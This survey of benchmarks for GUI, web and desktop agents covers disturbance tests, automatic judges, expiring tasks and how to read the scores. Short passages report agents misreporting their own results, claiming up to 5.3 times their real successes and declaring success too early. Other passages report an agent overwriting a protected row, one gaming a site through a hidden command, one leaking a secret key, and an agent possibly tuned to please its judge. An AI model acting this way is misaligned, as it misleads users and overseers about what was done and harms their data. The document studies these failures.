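Agents did much better when they could simply close a dialog. When an update prompt offered both "Install Now" and "Close", they usually closed it. With two-button dialogs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96% of the tasks it had completed without a dialog. That fell to 41% when the only option was the longer route, such as installing the update and then returning to the task. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the rate fell from 82% to 9%. A test that mostly used dialogs with a close button would make both agents look robust to interruptions.

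One of GPT-4o's failures resembles the unnoticed failed actions in AndroidReality. An app crashed after the agent had typed a search term. The agent reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term. The search bar now contained a suggestion from the app, but the agent's history still recorded the original term.

Different models coped best in the two tests. In Yang and colleagues' recordings, GPT-4o passed almost nothing, with or without abnormal situations, mainly because of poor grounding. In a separate test, it located only 3% of the targets. Chen and colleagues took the positions of buttons from the text description of the screen, which mostly removed that problem. When they made Gemini work from screenshots alone, its clean score fell from 80.3% to 45.3%, a much larger drop than the interruptions had caused.

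### Newer models and a ten-step limit

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with 42 kinds of disturbance. Of the 207 tasks, 172 use saved copies of websites such as Google and YouTube, and 35 use five open-source Android apps. Six of the seven agents used GPT-5.5, and the other, Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent attempted each task three times in each condition, and the main score is pass@3.

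Disturbances lowered the success rates of all seven agents, with relative drops from 13.8% to 78.6%. The agents rank differently depending on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or relative to the original success rate. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and WebVoyager from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both lost 13 to 14 points, but the relative loss was about 17% for Self-Operating Computer and 43% for WebVoyager.

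The largest relative drop, AppAgent's, is based on very few tasks. AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E, the two phone agents, each solved 14 of the 35 phone tasks in the clean condition. With disturbances, AppAgent solved three and Mobile-Agent-E solved nine, a difference that their clean scores did not predict. Both used GPT-5.5, so the scaffold is the likely cause, although with only 35 tasks, chance could have had a considerable effect.

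Pass@3 can also hide a loss of reliability. If an agent's chance of completing a task on one attempt fell from 90% to 60%, its expected pass@3 would fall only from 99.9% to 93.6%, although a user who makes each request once would see the full 30-point drop.

The ten-step limit has the opposite effect. An agent that needs eight steps for a clean task and three more to dismiss a cookie notice would fail the disturbed version even if it made no mistakes. Wu and colleagues defend the limit with a pilot study in which people completed a sample of disturbed tasks within ten steps. That shows the tasks were possible, but an agent may need more attempts than a person to find a small close button. Some agents can also combine several operations in one step, so the same limit doesn't allow every agent the same amount of work. The scores don't separate runs that reached the limit from other failures,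 so it is unclear how much of the loss came from agents running out of steps. AndroidReality largely avoids this problem by allowing 20 times as many steps as a person took.

To score safety, Wu and colleagues listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task. A run scores 1 if it avoids all of them and 0 otherwise, however serious the lapse. With disturbances added, the share of safe runs fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. Some disturbances lead to a page announcing that the agent has been hijacked, and reaching that page counts as unsafe. The clean version has no such page, so part of the fall comes from adding traps to the test, though agents did often fall into them.

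**Changes of route.** To measure how far a disturbance changes what an agent does, Wu and colleagues compare its clean and disturbed runs step by step. They count the steps replaced (*S*), missing (*D*) and added (*I*), then divide by the number of steps in the clean run:

action difference rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If a clean run takes four steps, and the disturbed run replaces one of them and adds two to close an advert, three steps have changed and the rate is 3/4, or 0.75. The agents' average rates ranged from 0.79 to 1.34. Self-Operating Computer had the highest rate and succeeded most often with disturbances, while AppAgent was lowest on both measures. An agent can have a high rate because it found a way around the problem, or a low rate because it gave up early.

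Even when both runs succeeded, the average rate was 0.81. Wu and colleagues attribute that difference to the disturbances, but agents often take different routes even when nothing has changed. Comparing two runs of the same task without disturbances would show how much of the 0.81 is ordinary variation.

GPT-5.5 also served as the verifier for all these measures, so it scored runs by agents built on the same model. Any bias towards those agents would affect the comparison between agents more than the drop for a single agent, since the same verifier scored both conditions. In the pilot, its decisions matched those of human judges 94% of the time on success and 97% of the time on safety.

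### How often disturbances occur

None of these tests measures how often a phone user would meet each disturbance, so none can give the loss to expect in ordinary use. Suppose a task meets at most one disturbance. If disturbance *d* occurs in a share *q_d* of tasks and lowers success by *L_d* points, then:

expected loss = Σ *q_d* *L_d*

AndroidReality estimates how many points an agent loses to disturbances, but it fixes their frequency by putting one in every task. GUI-Owl-7B's 15.5-point drop is therefore its expected loss when every task is disturbed. With the same mix of disturbances, the expected loss would be about 1.6 points if one task in ten were disturbed and nearly 8 if half were.

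Averaging results over users can hide how much a display setting affects some of them. The GUI-Owl agents lost an average of 47 points on the tasks that Liu and colleagues ran with a compact display. Someone who prefers that display has it on for every task, so they would see the full loss on similar tasks, while someone with the default display would see none.

The number of interruptions depends on how long a task takes as well as on the user. If an interruption has a 1% chance of arriving at each step, about 10% of 10-step tasks and 26% of 30-step tasks will have at least one. A slow agent will be interrupted more often than a fast one doing the same task.

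Benchmarks also need evidence for how severe they make their disturbances. In AndroidReality's lost-tap setting, each action has an 8% chance of being lost, so a 10-step task has a 57% chance of losing at least one. Liu and colleagues don't cite measurements from real phones for the 8% rate. Chen and colleagues say that their mix of interruptions, 43% of which concern the network, reflects what users encounter, but they don't give usage data.

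In Yang and colleagues' recordings, 200 of the 5,318 tasks (3.8%) involved an abnormal situation. This is the closest thing to a measured frequency, but they didn't design the collection to estimate one, and it covers websites and desktop programs, not phones. The volunteers were also using familiar sites, where they may already have logged in and dismissed the cookie notice. An agent on a newly reset device would meet login requests and cookie notices more often.

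Even if we knew how often these problems occur in real use, a one-point drop in success rate wouldn't always mean the same amount of harm. GUI-Owl-7B wasted time but changed nothing when it kept tapping beside the Right button. It did more harm when it saved Hugo Pereira's phone number in the Company field, because the contact looked finished and the user might not discover the mistake until they tried to call him.

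## Live websites that change

Companies redesign live websites, withdraw products and block automated visitors, so researchers don't need to add disturbances. Online-Mind2Web tests web agents (device-control agents that work through a browser) under these conditions. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, April 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. The best of six agents completed 61% of the tasks, whereas developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark that also used live sites.

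### Six agents in April 2025

Each task gives the agent a website and a goal. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that tracks published scores, gives the example of finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Xue and colleagues started every agent on the right site and told it not to use Google Search. At least two people judged each run from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

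OpenAI's Operator passed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 passed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%. The best of those four was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. According to Steel.dev, Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, which take a person up to five steps. It completed 49.0% of the medium tasks (six to ten steps) and 32.4% of the hard ones (eleven or more).

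### Reasons for the gap

Many WebVoyager tasks are easy. The benchmark covers only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks. Xue and colleagues tested how much browsing the tasks require by building an agent that enters one Google query and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, though only 3% of the hard ones in Online-Mind2Web. The team checked the WebVoyager results by hand, so the 51% isn't due to a lenient automatic judge.

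WebVoyager's judge can be too lenient because it is a language model that relies partly on the agent's final answer, which may describe things the agent never did. The judge also sees the screenshots. On Online-Mind2Web, it agreed with people on only 71.3% of runs by Browser Use, an open-source agent. People passed 30.0% of those runs. The judge would have passed at most 58.7%, even if every disagreement were a false pass.

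Browser Use's developers used this judge to get their score of nearly 90% on WebVoyager. If it made mistakes just as often there, lenient grading would explain at most about half of the 60-point gap. It may have made fewer mistakes, since its designers found that it agreed with people 85.3% of the time on WebVoyager tasks.

Xue and colleagues point out that the same goal can be much harder to reach on one site than another. Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors, and these controls differ from site to site. Nobody ran the same goals on both benchmarks' sites, so the effect of the sites is unknown.

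The longer tasks seem to lower Operator's score more than the wider range of sites does. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks, not far below its reported WebVoyager score, but only about 53% of the rest.

### Tasks that expire

Many of the new benchmark's tasks come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks that people recorded on real websites. Xue and colleagues checked a random sample of 650 original tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference solution. A task becomes invalid when nobody can complete it any more, for example because the site has removed a feature. An outdated solution makes a recorded test wrong, but it matters less on a live site, where an agent can find another way to reach the same goal. The 47% figure doesn't show how many tasks had each problem. If tasks went out of date at a steady rate over roughly two years, about 27% of those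 not yet affected became invalid or outdated each year.

Xue and colleagues kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a smaller live version and wrote 75 new ones. They also committed to replacing expired tasks with others of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. That measure doesn't capture how awkward a site is to use, so replacing tasks could change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. For example, if the maintainers replaced 60 of the 300 tasks with ones on which an agent scores 15 points higher than on the old ones, its overall score would rise by 3 points.

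The benchmark's mix of tasks appears to have changed already, judging by the published scores. Careerflow, the company that supplies its human reviewers, lists results by difficulty on the page *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 77.1% on easy tasks, 71.3% on medium and 55.4% on hard. These scores match 64 of 83, 102 of 143 and 41 of 74, and those totals are the original mix. The November 2025 version of Yutori's Navigator agent scored 90.1% on easy tasks. No whole number of passes out of 83 gives that figure, but 73 out of 81 does. Navigator's other two scores fit 109 of 143 medium tasks and 54 of 76 hard ones.

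The two agents therefore probably attempted slightly different sets of tasks. The totals don't show how many tasks the maintainers replaced, because swapping one easy task for another leaves them unchanged.

Keeping expired tasks would also distort comparisons, since a newer agent would fail tasks that an older one could have completed. Some developers remove expired tasks before reporting a score. An agent that passes 270 of 300 tasks scores 90.0%, but if its developer drops ten of the failures as impossible, it scores 93.1%.

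A fairer comparison between years would use only the tasks that both versions share. Ohio State University's OSU NLP Group, which maintains the leaderboard, publishes human verdicts for each task, so this is possible for some agents. The sites will still have changed between the two tests. Running the old and new agents on the same day would solve this, but outsiders can't keep a copy of an agent like Operator, which ran only on OpenAI's own remote browser.

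### Sites that block agents

Xue and colleagues also removed tasks on sites where CAPTCHAs or other bot protection stopped agents from finishing. Tests in commercial phone apps face the same obstacle. Removing these tasks makes sense for measuring navigation, because a blocked run gives little evidence of whether the agent could have used the site. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead give each run separate scores for process and outcome. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall can get full marks for process but still fail on outcome.

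Users mostly care whether a task gets done, so a task on a site that blocks the agent counts as a failure. If a share *c* of a user's tasks are on such sites, and the agent succeeds at a rate *S* on the rest, its overall success rate is (1 − *c*) × *S*. For a user with one task in ten on a blocked site, an agent that scores 97% on the benchmark and does as well on the other sites would succeed about 87% of the time.

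Avoiding detection may affect the score even on the remaining sites. Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* lists stealthier browser infrastructure among the additions that helped Browser Use, an agent from his company of the same name, reach 97%. Sites might block an agent more often if it runs in an ordinary browser.

### How WebJudge grades a run

Human grading is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic verifier called WebJudge. It works in three steps:

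1. A language model extracts the key points of the request. For the job search, these would be full-time work, the legal field, San Diego County and the minimum salary.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher, so that a long run doesn't overwhelm the model with images.
3. The model reads the request, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

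Unlike WebVoyager's judge, WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer. It is also strict about filters. If the user wants something between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0 to $200, the run fails. Typing all the requirements into a search box also fails, since the results might not meet them all. A person might accept some of these runs if the agent ended up with a suitable item.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with people on an average of 85.7% of runs. Its success rates differed from theirs by only 3.8 points on average, because false passes and false failures partly cancelled out. Errors also partly cancelled out in *StructAgent* (2026), which uses a similar judge with a different model. A check of 150 runs found 7 false passes and 14 false failures, so the judge was wrong on 21 runs but undercounted successes by only 7.

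The errors don't cancel out in the same way at every level of success. Suppose a judge passes a share *a* of failed runs and fails a share *b* of successful ones. An agent with a true success rate *s* then gets a measured score of:

*m* = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

For Operator, the published scores and agreement rate imply that WebJudge failed 29 of the 184 runs that people had passed, and passed 20 of the 116 that people had failed, so *b* is about 16% and *a* is about 17%. If those rates stayed the same, an agent that completed every task would score about 84%.

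Scores for newer agents mostly show that WebJudge is too strict. The first four rows below come from Xue and colleagues, and the last four are Yutori's figures as listed by Steel.dev.

| Agent | People (%) | WebJudge (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | −0.7 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | −4.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | −9.0 |
| Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | −3.0 |
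| Claude 4.5 | 55.0 | 59.3 | +4.3 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0 | 47.7 | −13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | 57.3 | −11.7 |
| Navigator (November 2025) | 78.7 | 64.7 | −14.0 |

The choice of judge can also change the ranking. Human judges scored Claude 4.0 six points higher than Claude 4.5, while WebJudge scored it nearly twelve points lower.

A lenient judge instead counts some failures as successes. Rosset and colleagues, who were also promoting their own verifier, found false positive rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge. An agent that actually completes 80% of its tasks would score 89% if the judge passed 45% of its failures and made no other mistakes.

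If a judge is right only 85% of the time, a 97% score from it must be too high. The judge marked 3% of the runs as failures, so at most 3 of the 15 percentage points of error can be false failures. At least 12 must be false passes, which puts the true success rate between 82% and 88%.

Better automatic judges may be possible. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement with people for a judge that also checks the requests a web page sends. The test covered SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, which all succeed about 30% of the time, so it doesn't show how well the judge would do with an agent that rarely fails. In another collection of web-agent runs, which Rosset and colleagues cite, human annotators agreed with each other only 89.3% of the time.

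### Scores from late 2025 and 2026

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton, runs agents from different developers on shared software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of nine models on Online-Mind2Web with two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. The best score on the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page is 42.3%, from GPT-5 with SeeAct.

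GPT-5 scored 32.0% with Browser Use, about ten points lower than with SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with Browser Use (40.0%) than with SeeAct (36.7%). Each score comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so the top few entries on the leaderboard can't be reliably ranked. The leaderboard page doesn't identify the judge that scored the runs.

The leaderboard's maintainers have paused adding new models, so its best score of 42.3% is weak evidence of how well agents perform in late 2026. Cost is one obstacle to wider testing, and Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on this benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000.

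More recent results are much higher, but developers ran these agents themselves with their own scaffolds.

| System | Score (%) | Scaffold | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7 | Hark's own | Human reviewers |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3 | Yutori's own | Human reviewers |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97 | Clicks and types, and writes Python code to extract data | The developer's own AI judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | OpenAI's computer-use system | Not published |

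The first two scores come from Careerflow's list as of November 2026. They correspond to 293 and 292 passes out of 300, a difference of one task. Careerflow also lists an agent called ACT-2 at 57.3%, the same score Steel.dev lists for an earlier version, ACT-1, so some rows may be out of date.

Müller built a new judge because Browser Use Cloud now does much of its work in code. Screenshots don't show that work, so a judge that relies on them may treat a correct answer as invented. He says his team aligned the new judge with human verdicts, but he doesn't give an agreement rate. The judge also guided the automated process that improved the agent, so the agent may have learned to satisfy the judge. Müller's team kept some tasks out of that process and also reports gains on older task sets.

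The human-reviewed scores are stronger evidence that the benchmark is close to solved. Several reviewers judge each run, and the Wilson interval for 293 passes out of 300 is 95.3% to 98.9%. But developers pay Careerflow $3,500 for the review and supply the recordings, so the score doesn't show whether they tried several times and submitted their best set. Replacing tasks may have raised scores slightly, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 61% to 97%.

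The best agents can now complete nearly all of these 300 tasks, and the few remaining failures are of little use for ranking them. Müller attributes his agent's failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous requests and pages that have changed since the benchmark appeared. Another company, Blink, reports a perfect score. Both accounts could be true if the maintainers replaced the impossible tasks before Blink ran its agent.

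Success on Online-Mind2Web doesn't extend to all browser tasks. In July 2026, Steel.dev listed top scores of 33.3% on ClawBench and 51.9% on HealthAdminBench, two other tests of browser agents. Those tests may be harder, and developers may have spent less time tuning agents for them.

### The same tasks on clean and disturbed sites

Online-Mind2Web can't show how much a particular change to a website hurts an agent's performance, because nobody has an unchanged copy of the live site for comparison. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten artificial websites that they could change at will, then tested eight models on the same 149 tasks in one clean setting and six disturbed ones.

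The score is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. An agent can earn partial credit on a task it doesn't finish, so these scores aren't comparable with the success rates above. The table shows averages across all eight models.

| Setting | Checkpoints passed (%) | Drop (points) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9 | – | 62 |
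| Clutter in the page's code, such as hidden decoy elements | 49.9 | 4.0 | 64 |
| Altered text sizes, rotated elements and shifted positions | 45.8 | 8.1 | 64 |
| Each action has a 35% chance of failing | 46.2 | 7.7 | 67 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0 | 10.9 | 73 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3 | 22.6 | 87 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2 | 27.7 | 91 |

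All eight models did worse in every disturbed setting. Their order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between clean scores and average disturbed scores. The clean test was therefore a good guide to which model would do best on the disturbed sites, but it overestimated how well each would do.

The double-click settings lowered scores by far the most. Few websites require a double click, so these settings mainly test whether an agent detects that its usual action no longer works. Even when the page explained the change, the average model lost over 40% of its original score. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than most, falling from 55.0% to 39.0% with the explanation and to 28.9% without it.

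Part of that loss may come from the 100-step limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 97.7 steps when the page didn't explain the double click, so most of its runs must have reached or nearly reached the limit. People passed every checkpoint in all seven settings and never averaged more than 10.3 steps, so the tasks remained possible.

People averaged seven steps on the clean sites, while the models took 62 and still missed almost half the checkpoints. The scaffold may be a reason for this gap. With a better one, the same models might score higher, and their scores might drop less when the site changes.

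Bai and colleagues also compared how many tasks agents claimed to have completed with how many they had completed. Agents overestimated their success even on the clean sites, and the disturbances made this worse. In the worst case, an agent claimed 5.3 times as many successes as it had.

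## Longer and less tidy work on the desktop

OSWorld went from largely unsolved to nearly solved in a little over two years. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the benchmark in April 2024 with 369 tasks on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Linux. Typical tasks include duplicating two slides or adding page numbers to a document. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model at the time completed 12.24%. By August 2026, the top system on a repaired version of the benchmark had scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run without the accessibility tree or a separate tool for running code.

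These agents haven't necessarily overtaken people. The human score comes from college students who attempted the original tasks, some of which were faulty, and nobody has published a human score for the repaired set. Longer tasks are still difficult. In June 2026, the lab released OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the best agent completed 20.6% of them.

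### What the Verified revision repaired

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed or started blocking agents. Some tasks had unclear instructions, rejected correct answers or began before a program had finished loading. Many of the repairs could change an agent's score even if the agent stayed the same.

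| Repair | Example | Likely effect on an unchanged agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept other correct answers | Any valid treatment of the header rows counts when the agent joins two CSV files | Up |
| Give partial credit | A document comparison returns a value from 0 to 1 instead of pass or fail | Up |
| Replace a website that blocks agents | A ticket task moves from SeatGeek to Ticketek | Up |
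| Wait for programs to load | The setup software waits for LibreOffice before placing the cursor | Up |
| Narrow the instructions | The agent may use only GIMP's built-in features | Up or down |

XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checking programs and edited instructions only when necessary. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the July 2025 update had changed most of the instructions, and that the lab had since edited another 10% or so. Scores from before and after the update therefore come from different tests, even though developers often call both OSWorld.

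### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI reviewed the 361 tasks that don't require Google Drive. One author classified every task, and another checked a random sample. They found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. The remaining 55% or so depend heavily on the graphical interface.

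In one OSWorld task, the agent must fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a short script. OSWorld accepts either method, so a higher score may reflect better programming rather than better use of the screen. Even agents without a separate code tool can write and run scripts. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for a task that involved building a table of contacts.

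Most of the tasks are also short. The median task needs six actions, and only about 12% need more than 20.

Understanding the request is sometimes harder than carrying it out. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. That could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether the task was fair. They don't estimate the share of tasks that are ambiguous, but suggest it is at most 28%, since people completed 72%. That limit only covers ambiguity that made people fail, so many more tasks could be ambiguous if people usually guessed correctly.

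About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. Errors that cause correct work to fail limit the score an agent can reach without exploiting a fault, to about 90% if all the errors were of this kind. Other errors make a task easier. For example, one checker accepts any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom level, even to an unreadable 10%. Small differences between the top agents may therefore reflect the remaining errors more than ability. Another 10% or so of the tasks use live web data, so their difficulty can change over time.

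Epoch AI is less concerned that OSWorld uses Linux and mostly open-source programs, although most people use Windows and Microsoft Office. Developers probably train agents on the more popular software, so OSWorld may underestimate how well agents use it. Epoch AI also cites evidence that training on one operating system helps on another, though less than training on that system. The phone results from MobileBench-OL fit this view, since agents did better in popular apps than in less common ones. But nobody has run the same OSWorld tasks in both LibreOffice and Microsoft Office, so the underestimate remains a plausible guess.

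### Repeating and rewording the same tasks

To measure the effect of unclear instructions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions using information from the checking programs, while trying not to give away the solutions. They also tested small cosmetic changes to the desktop and gave agents up to five retries after a failure. Each cell below gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs.

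| Condition | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Kimi 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 / 45.4 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 50.8 / 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes | 56.1 / 41.6 | 67.5 / 55.7 | 51.6 / 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1 / 57.6 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 55.5 / 38.2 |
| Retries without an explanation | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 62.3 / 49.6 |
| Retries with specific feedback | 73.0 / 63.2 | 77.4 / 70.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |

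GPT-5 gained 10.5 points from clearer instructions alone, so many of its original failures came from interpreting the request differently from what the checker required. Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than retries did, while Kimi gained more from retries. Specific feedback helped all three models most, but a real user could give it only after noticing what had gone wrong.

The cosmetic changes had much smaller effects. Only Claude's loss was statistically significant: the number of tasks it completed in every run fell by a net 20. The table understates the effect because one of the three runs in the changed condition was an original run, without the changes. If the whole 2.7-point drop in Claude's average came from the other two runs, those two averaged about 4 points lower.

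Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried to make three smaller models more consistent by turning off random word selection. This improved consistency for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 but reduced it for a Qwen model. OpenCUA still completed an average of 25.9% of tasks per run but only 18.0% in all three runs. The two figures would have matched if every run had been identical. Timing and other small differences in the environment can therefore make an agent unreliable even without random word selection.

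### Pop-ups, stray clicks and lost connections

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger disturbances, applying nine kinds to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks to make 3,321 disturbed tasks. None of the disturbances comes from an attacker, despite the benchmark's name.

- Five affect what the agent sees: pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, marks on the screen, subtitles and overlapping windows.
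- Two interfere with its work: an accidental click and a minimised program.
- Two create a problem with the computer or account: a lost network connection and a request to log in.

Sun and colleagues report substantial losses even from minor disturbances, and use runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B to show how they happen. The agent clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering its target, and missed buttons after the resolution changed. When an accidental click opened a menu, it focused on the menu instead of continuing to create a file. Agents made similar mistakes on phones with disturbances. When the network was down, UI-TARS kept trying as if the connection worked. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each mistake occurs.

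The test allows only 15 steps, so some of the losses may come from agents running out of steps, as with RealGUINoise's ten-step limit. A lost connection or a missing password may make a task impossible. The agent should then stop and tell the user, but the task would still count as a failure in an ordinary success rate.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced short desktop tasks with 108 longer ones, such as submitting an expense claim, editing a video or completing a visa application. Nearly two-thirds require at least two apps or services. The researchers host 31 websites for the benchmark, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and a bank, so they can reset every account and avoid CAPTCHAs. In some tasks, new messages arrive during the run or the agent has to ask a simulated user for information.

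The verifier checks the final state of the files and websites against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the credit earned across these checkpoints, averaged over all tasks. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. Most checks are ordinary programs, but a language model determines about 12% of the total score.

The table gives results from runs with a limit of 500 steps. "Batched" agents can take several actions in one step.

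| Agent | Full completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Average steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6 | 54.8 | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2 | 48.9 | 161 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0 | 49.5 | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9 | 49.1 | 318 | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3 | 41.5 | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6 | 22.3 | 327 | $2 |

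Based on its two main scores, Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the available credit on tasks it didn't finish. GPT-5.5 earned about 42%, so Opus's main advantage was that it finished more tasks. But there were only 108 tasks, so the 95% Wilson interval for Opus's full-completion rate runs from about 14% to 29%.

The partial score measures how much of the required result an agent produced, but not how useful that result is. A half-edited video may save a person some work, while a visa application with one wrong answer could cause more trouble than an unfinished one.

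The step limit affects some agents much more than others. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with 150, 300 or 500 steps. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists partial scores at 150 steps of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Opus 4.7 taking one action at a time. The two are almost level at 500 steps, so GPT-5.5's 26-point lead at 150 steps came mostly from how much each agent could do per step.

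### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, a user asks the agent to claim travel costs for the NeurIPS conference and a talk at Stanford. Yuan and colleagues describe a run of this task in which the agent used five applications.

The agent began with the travel policy, which gives an account code for each kind of expense and lists the documents the user must attach. It then searched the user's email for receipts. One Airbnb receipt listed four nights at $461.50 each, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in tax. The agent had to use the total, $2,353.99, and compare it with the bank record.

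The form also required an employee number and a cost centre, which weren't in the request or the emails. The agent found them at step 139 in an earlier expense report. At step 249, it filtered the bank transactions to show travel payments. It later wrote a Python script to create three documents containing the evidence, then filled in five expense lines, attached the documents and chose an approver. It submitted the claim at step 492.

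The run earned a partial score of 0.76. The claim had errors in the location used for the daily allowance, and its attachments were missing some images. The full-completion measure counts this run as a failure, the same as one in which the agent never opened the form. The user would have a submitted claim that looked finished but might come back for corrections.

### Why the agents didn't finish

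The expense claim shows how an agent can lose a requirement between reading it and acting on it, and Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in other long runs. The agents often kept important details only in their earlier reasoning, and those details could disappear before the agents needed them. The researchers conclude that most failures didn't come from basic clicking or coding.

Some agents missed information that arrived during the task. In one task, an accountant asks the agent to prepare purchase orders following a manager's rules. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Claude Opus 4.7 left the spreadsheet's protected row unchanged but missed a software approval that came later. GPT-5.5 edited the file directly and overwrote that row.

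Agents also guessed or continued without evidence when they should have asked. One visa task requires proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. Opus 4.7 stopped and asked for a new certificate, then verified it before submitting, but it lost credit because the checker compared the answers incorrectly.

Agents often stopped without checking their work. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in each run, and people verified the labels. According to the labels, GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared success in 90 of 108 runs, and ran out of time or steps in only one. Opus 4.7 stopped too early or wrongly declared success in 86 runs, and ran out of time or steps in 26. Each model devoted less than 7% of its activity to recovery and repair combined.

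Yuan and colleagues argue that agents struggle most with information they have to infer, track or update. The raw scores don't clearly support that ranking. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed three of the ten tasks in which requirements changed, a higher rate than either achieved overall. The researchers rely more on reading individual runs, which lets them separate failures caused by a particular difficulty from failures that happened before the agent reached it. With only ten tasks, neither the scores nor the run readings can show precisely how much changing requirements matter.

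The test itself may also cause some failures. The labels flag a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the recorded result in 46 of GPT-5.5's runs and 43 of Opus 4.7's. A website reset, an expired session or a checking error could cause such a mismatch, so these runs shouldn't all count as correct work that the verifier rejected.

Other runs passed in ways that might not work outside the benchmark. In a hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 had trouble closing a moving pop-up. It read the website's code, found a hidden command for opening the checkout page and used it to get full marks. A commercial site might block that command or change it without notice. An agent can also get a full score while causing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a coding task but published a secret access key with the project. Only a separate safety check detected this.

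### Scores since June 2026

Developers have reported much higher scores for newer systems, but under different conditions. Yutori reported in August that the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June. The later results below come from Steel.dev and its *OSWorld 2.0*, which track scores that developers publish.

| System | Partial score (%) | Full completion (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
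| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | Run by the benchmark's creators |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6 | Not published | Run by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | – | Offline subset with simulated delays; best result at any effort setting |
| Simular Sai | 73.0 | 28.25 | Run by Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
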